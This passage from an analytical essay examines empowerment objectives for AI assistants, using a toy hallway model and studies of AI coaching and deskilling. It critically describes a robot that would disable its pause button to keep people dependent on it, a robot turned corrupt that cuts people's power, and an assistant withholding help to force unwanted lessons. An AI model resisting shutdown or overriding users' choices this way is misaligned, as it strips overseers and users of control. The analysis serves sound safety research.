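| Power that depends on the robot, y − x | Rough condition in the proof | Condition with the penalty 2^(−y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any | Any |
| 2 bits | 51% | 34% |
| 5 bits | 20% | 3% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |

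Both columns fall as dependence rises, so the proposition's main conclusion still holds after the correction and becomes more worrying. Ten bits is a large gap: it means having about 1,000 times as many goals within reach. If a person relied on the robot that much, it would disable the pause button even if it expected them to press it only once in 500 steps.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because the robot resists only when resisting increases human power by its measure. Most people would accept this kind of resistance in some cases. A ventilator, for example, should be hard to switch off by accident. But the robot's calculation treats a decision to pause it as a random event, like a power cut, and gives no weight to the possibility that the person has noticed something wrong. The robot would resist just as strongly if its help were making the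 person miserable, because the formula has no term for misery.

Disabling the buttons would also replace one kind of revocability with a worse problem, which Pettit would not consider progress. The person would no longer have to worry that somebody will turn the robot off, but most of their control would depend on a robot that they can't turn off themselves.

Fading skills make this worse. In the hallway, 2 of the person's 3 bits depend on the robot, so under the stricter condition the robot leaves the pause button on as long as the chance of a pause is below 34%. If the person's skills fade until all 3 bits depend on the robot, the limit falls to 14%. A person who paused the robot one day in five, perhaps to practice, could do so at the start but not after their skills had gone.

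## Changing the objective so that dependence counts

An assistant can open doors on request, hand over the keys or teach someone to pick the locks. Each gives the person in the hallway 3 bits of control, and most of the objectives described so far score them equally. Developers could change that by scoring what people can do alone, or by making the assistant plan for its own failure. They could also have it make binding promises or give resources away, or reward it when people become more able.

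To compare these changes, suppose the assistant adds up the bits of control the person can expect at each step, with each step counting 95% as much as the one before. This sum is simpler than any of the published objectives. Someone who always has 1 bit scores 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20, and someone who always has 3 bits scores 60. An assistant that opens doors on request and never fails therefore scores 60. Teaching scores about 51 if the lessons take five steps, during which the person has only 1 bit, and then give them 3 bits permanently. Cutting keys scores 58 because it takes only one step. An assistant that maximizes this sum will therefore open doors rather than teach or cut keys.

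### Scoring what people can do alone

If the sum counts only unaided control, opening doors scores 20, the same as doing nothing, while lessons still score 51 and keys still score 58.

A developer could also average the two kinds of score, with weight w on unaided control and 1 − w on control with the assistant. Opening doors then scores 60 − 40w, so lessons score higher once w is above about 0.23. In the model with two kinds of control, the right weight would be 1 − b if all unaided control is self-won. Nobody knows b, but a rough estimate is enough here, because lessons score higher for any b below about 0.77.

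Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar idea into an AI coach for people learning to race drones. Their "Value of Independence" is the score a learner could expect on the task if the coach stopped helping at that moment. They assume the learner only wants to fly well now and will willingly rely on the coach, so they treat coaching as a game between two players with different aims.

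Unaided control is hard to measure because an assistant that is always on only sees how people do with its help. It could switch itself off now and then to see how they do without it, which is reasonable in a video game but unsafe on a motorway. Wang and colleagues found their measure too demanding to estimate even in simulation, so they rewarded the coach for increases in a simulated learner's skill instead. They prove that this substitute moves in the same direction as the original measure, as long as more skill never makes unaided performance worse.

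### Planning for failure

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham suggest a different remedy. The robot's model of the world would include a chance, at every step, that the robot stops working, temporarily or permanently. A robot that plans with this model should avoid making people depend too much on its presence.

With a 5% chance of permanent failure at each step, opening doors scores

20 + 2/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 40.5

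The 20 comes from the 1 bit that the person always has. The second term comes from the 2 bits that depend on the assistant. Their contribution shrinks with each step because later steps count for less and because the assistant may have failed by then.

| What the assistant does | Score if it never fails | Score with a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Opens doors on request | 60 | 40.5 |
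| Teaches lock-picking | 51 | 51 |
| Hands over keys | 58 | 58 |

Lessons score higher than opening doors once the failure rate passes about 1.5%. That rate affects this choice exactly as much as a 23% weight on unaided control.

The table assumes that the assistant always finishes the lessons. If it can fail partway through, and an unfinished course teaches nothing, lessons score about 45 at a 5% failure rate. They beat opening doors when the failure rate is between about 2.2% and 36%. Above that, the assistant would probably fail before finishing the course. A higher failure rate can therefore lead an assistant with this discount factor to teach a short course, but not one of eight steps or more, because opening doors would then win at every failure rate.

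The sum also leaves out the skills that people lose while the assistant works. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people whose reliance on AI changes with how well it performs, which affects how much they practise. It proves that AI help can raise performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than it would have been without AI. As an extreme case, suppose the person in the hallway immediately forgets how to open even the two easy doors. Lessons are then the better choice at any failure rate above about 0.9%, and above about 10.5% the person would be better off never having had the assistant.

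Adding a failure rate to the objective accounts only for the assistant's reliability. If the assistant never fails, the objective still favors opening doors for the person over teaching them, however much they would benefit from learning. At any failure rate, it also favors giving them keys over teaching them, because keys take less time and last just as well.

### An assistant that turns against people

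Heitzig and Potham's appendix also covers a worse case, in which the robot becomes permanently corrupt and tries to reduce people's power. This changes the comparison between keys and lessons, because a corrupt robot could take the keys back. Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of turning corrupt at each step, and once corrupt it confiscates any keys and locks every door. Opening doors now scores about 31 and handing over keys about 29. Lessons score about 42, even if corruption can interrupt them, because someone who has finished the course can still pick the locks.

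To model this, Heitzig and Potham reverse the sign of human power once the robot is corrupt, so the formula that made the robot raise people's power now makes it lower their power. They reverse the sign again when the uncorrupted robot evaluates such a future.

They only sketch this method, and as written it would make the robot prefer turning corrupt and leaving the person powerless to continuing to help. With a penalty of 2^(−I) at each step, as in the robot doorman example, and a discount factor of 0.95, the total penalty is 20/8, or 2.5, if the robot keeps helping and the person has 3 bits for ever. If the robot turns corrupt and leaves the person with 0 bits for ever, the penalties add up to 20, but the second reversal turns 20 into 1/20, or 0.05, which is the lower score. Developers could avoid this by using the reversed formula only to predict what a corrupt robot would do, and the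 ordinary formula to score the result.

### Promises and gifts

People can also lose an assistant's help when its behavior changes, which a binding promise would prevent. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 9 concerns a robot that can commit itself to any fixed plan, and one perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. They prove that the robot can do no better than to commit to the plan it would have followed anyway. The robot acts the same way with or without the promise, but with it the person knows what to expect, and so can plan at least as well for every goal they might have.

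For example, suppose the person can also climb into each of the six locked rooms through a window, which works half the time. They climb because they doubt that the assistant would open a door if they asked. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ at 2 and no discount, they have log2(2 + 6 × 0.25), or about 1.8 bits. Once the assistant promises to open the doors, they ask instead and have log2(2 + 6), or 3 bits.

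The promise has done some good, but now the person has no reason to keep climbing. If they get out of practice, they will have only 1 bit without the assistant, down from 1.8. Commitments make people depend more on help by making it more predictable.

The proposition also covers only the robot's own choices. A robot can't promise not to break down, and its promises don't bind the company that runs it. With GPT-4o, for example, the company decided to withdraw the model. Protecting users from such a decision would take a promise from the company, such as a long notice period that users could enforce in court.

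Giving people things outright protects them from breakdowns as well as from a supplier's change of mind. In the hallway, giving people keys is better than opening doors for them once the failure rate is above about 0.3%. The lump sums in Kenya worked in much the same way.

But an assistant can only give people things that work without it, such as a finished program, and not the judgement to see when the program is wrong. Some things are also dangerous to give. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to withhold the means of self-harm unless it estimates that the person is very unlikely to use them that way. This is sensible for some things, but it lets the robot decide what people can be trusted with.

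### Rewarding people's progress

If people benefit more from learning than from being given the same control, the developer has to add that difference to the objective. In the hallway, lessons would score higher than keys only if each bit the person gained through them counted for 23% more than other bits. Lessons would need a 29% bonus to score higher than an assistant that opens doors and never fails. In the model with two kinds of control, with b at 0.3, a self-won bit is worth more than three times as much as a granted one, so either bonus would be modest by comparison.

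A reward for progress also has to subtract any decline. Otherwise an assistant could let a person's skill lapse, teach it again and collect the reward twice. Wang and colleagues base their coach's reward on the change in skill from one step to the next, whether up or down, so the coach gains nothing by doing this.

Researchers have built AI tutors for subjects such as mathematics and programming, and assistants that teach physical skills such as driving and flying by sharing the controls with the learner. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (2019) reports that people who trained with a robot sharing control kept improving after the help ended, while people who practised without that help levelled off.

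In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained drivers with a motorized steering wheel that, at its highest setting, cancels the driver's own force and steers by itself. The help fades as the driver improves, until the wheel conveys only the feel of the road. Drivers who trained this way raced better and more consistently than drivers who practised alone or had full help throughout.

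Wang and colleagues' coach blends an expert program's commands with the learner's and decides from moment to moment how much to intervene. In their simulations, beginners learn mostly from success and skilled pilots learn more from their mistakes, so letting people fail can be useful. Thirty-three people flew two test laps alone, trained for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches, and then flew two more laps alone.

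| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the learner's skill | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Fades its help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.00 |
| Intervenes as little as possible | 6.2% | 1.11 |

The first group clearly improved. But with 11 people per group, the differences between the coaches could be chance (p-values ran from 0.09 to 0.16). Nobody trained without a coach, so the study can't show that the first coach is better than ordinary practice. Wang and colleagues based the second coach on Shen and colleagues' method. The original method adjusted the help to each driver's performance, so it might have done better than this fixed version.

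Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, did include people who practised alone. Their assistant steers learners toward situations in which they do much better with help than without it, then reduces its help, on the theory that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond their unaided ability. The gap between performance with and without help is a measure of dependence, expressed in task performance instead of bits.

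Dependence at a given moment isn't always bad, because it can show where practice would be most useful. But an assistant that was rewarded for finding gaps in a person's skill and planned months ahead would have a reason to keep those gaps open. Srivastava and colleagues' assistant avoided this problem because it planned only a short way ahead, and in their studies with people its estimates stayed fixed for the whole session.

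They tested it on 60 people in a driving simulator, 30 racing and 30 parallel parking, in groups of ten. On the racetrack, people who trained with the assistant cut their unaided lap times about five times as much as people whose inputs the computer blended with an expert's. People who practised alone cut their lap times even more, but they crashed more than twice as often while practising, and they improved less in smoothness and in how closely they matched an expert's driving. In parking, the assistant's clearest advantage appeared when people started from an angle they hadn't practised. Srivastava and colleagues didn't test how long these gains lasted.

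All these coaches had a set skill to teach, but a general assistant doesn't. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want to understand taxes or may just want to finish. Empowerment was originally attractive because the assistant wouldn't have to work out what people want, but it would have to if it were rewarded for their progress.

### Lessons people didn't ask for

In the hallway, lessons beat opening doors at a 5% failure rate even if the person objects. For five steps, the assistant leaves six doors shut that it could easily open, though the person may need something behind one of them or have no interest in locks. Bandura's account of proxy agency allows for a preference not to learn, since people often rely on others to avoid work they don't want. An assistant that overrode that preference to raise their future control would reduce their present control over a matter that is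 theirs to decide.

Refusing to help can also fail to reduce dependence. According to research described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and people may get round the restriction.

Maier and colleagues tried to change how people use an assistant without restricting it. In their experiment, 704 adults in Britain practised fractions and then took a test alone. Most had an assistant that offered guidance first and gave the full answer only if they asked. Some of these people also got feedback, some played for points, some had both, and others had neither. The feedback came after each problem and described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, but didn't tell them what to do next. A correct answer earned 10 points if they reached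 it alone or with guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

People who saw the feedback asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with about 16% for those who didn't. They also got about 66% of the test right, compared with 60%. Both differences were only just statistically significant. The feedback made people less likely to ask for an answer again on the next problem, though it didn't stop them from ever asking.

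The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. People who played for points without feedback used the assistant less, but when they used it, they still asked for the whole answer 63% of the time. Their average test score, 58%, was the lowest of any group. The points were worth no money, so a stronger incentive might have worked. Still, the result fits the older finding that rewards with conditions attached can discourage people.

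The experiment only weakly supports the idea that the assistant was harmful in the first place. People who had it without feedback or points scored 62%, compared with 65% for people who had no AI, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

Counting how often people ask for help would be a poor way to measure dependence. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports that skill growth in the logic-puzzle experiment depended more on how much independent reasoning people kept doing than on how often they asked for help. Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 participants. People did better alone afterwards if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had told them the next move. These are correlations,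 and stronger players may have prompted more explanation. But they suggest that an assistant could answer every request and still leave people with something to work out.

### People who can't do it alone

Some people can't gain control by themselves, however good the lessons are. Suppose the person in the hallway can't grip a key or a lock pick. Keys and lessons both leave them with 1 bit, and only an assistant that opens doors gives them 3. If the objective counts only unaided control, opening doors for this person and ignoring them both score 20, so an assistant with anything else to do would ignore them.

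Independence doesn't require doing everything without help. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 5* (2017) treats living independently as the freedom to choose and control one's life, and rejects the idea that it only means carrying out daily activities by oneself. UN guidelines on moving people out of institutions list the features that make a place an institution, including having little say over who provides assistance, having no control over day-to-day decisions, and paternalism. Needing help is not on the list. By this standard, a disabled person who directs a reliable assistant may be more independent than someone who has to struggle through lessons that an assistant chose for them.

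This person does much better under an objective that includes the assistant's failure rate than under one that scores unaided control. Even at a 5% failure rate, opening doors scores 40.5, twice the score for doing nothing. Including the failure rate also gives the assistant a reason to arrange a backup, because a second assistant that fails independently at the same rate raises the score to 47.

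But the assumed failure rate can still put disabled people at a disadvantage when help is scarce. Suppose an assistant can help only one of two people, one who can learn to pick locks and one whose disability prevents it. Lessons add 31 to the first person's score. Opening doors adds 40 to the second person's score if the assistant never fails, but less than 31 if the failure rate is above 1.5%. This may be a fair comparison if the assistant really is that unreliable, but if the developer exaggerated the rate to encourage teaching, the disabled person loses help because of the exaggeration.

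A narrower rule would penalize the assistant only for reducing a person's unaided control below what it would have been without the assistant. There would be no penalty for opening doors that the person could never have opened alone. The penalty would be 1 bit if the person forgot how to open two doors they used to manage, and more if they would have learned to open others by now. The developer would have to estimate how each person would have developed without the assistant, which is difficult, but the rule would protect skills without penalizing all help.

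### Who sets the rate

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* calls for AI systems that optimize for people's long-term capability and autonomy. Any objective that does this must set how much future independence is worth compared with help today. In Heitzig and Potham's proposal, the failure rate sets this value, and they suggest making it higher than 1 − γ, where γ is the robot's discount factor. If the robot weights each day 99% as much as the day before, the failure rate would be more than 1% a day, giving the robot an expected lifetime of less than 100 days.

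Few companies would describe their product that way. At that level, the rate serves to push the robot to teach people or hand things over, rather than to forecast failure. It would also affect decisions that have nothing to do with dependence. A robot that expected to fail within 100 days would have little reason to start a two-year project for someone, even if it would almost certainly last long enough to finish it.

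Developers are not well placed to choose the number alone, since many of them earn more when people keep coming back. Users could choose it themselves. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people operating a robot arm had a dial that set how much the system assisted them. That dial controls help in the moment, but a similar one could control how much weight an assistant gives to what its user will be able to do alone. Someone might turn it up for a language they were learning and down to zero for their tax return.

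Users will sometimes set the dial badly. The Turkish pupils who practised with AI overestimated how much they had learned, so they would probably have seen no need to turn it up. The setting may also affect other people. A doctor might be happy to rely on colonoscopy software for every procedure, but a patient treated when the software is down would want the doctor to have kept in practice.
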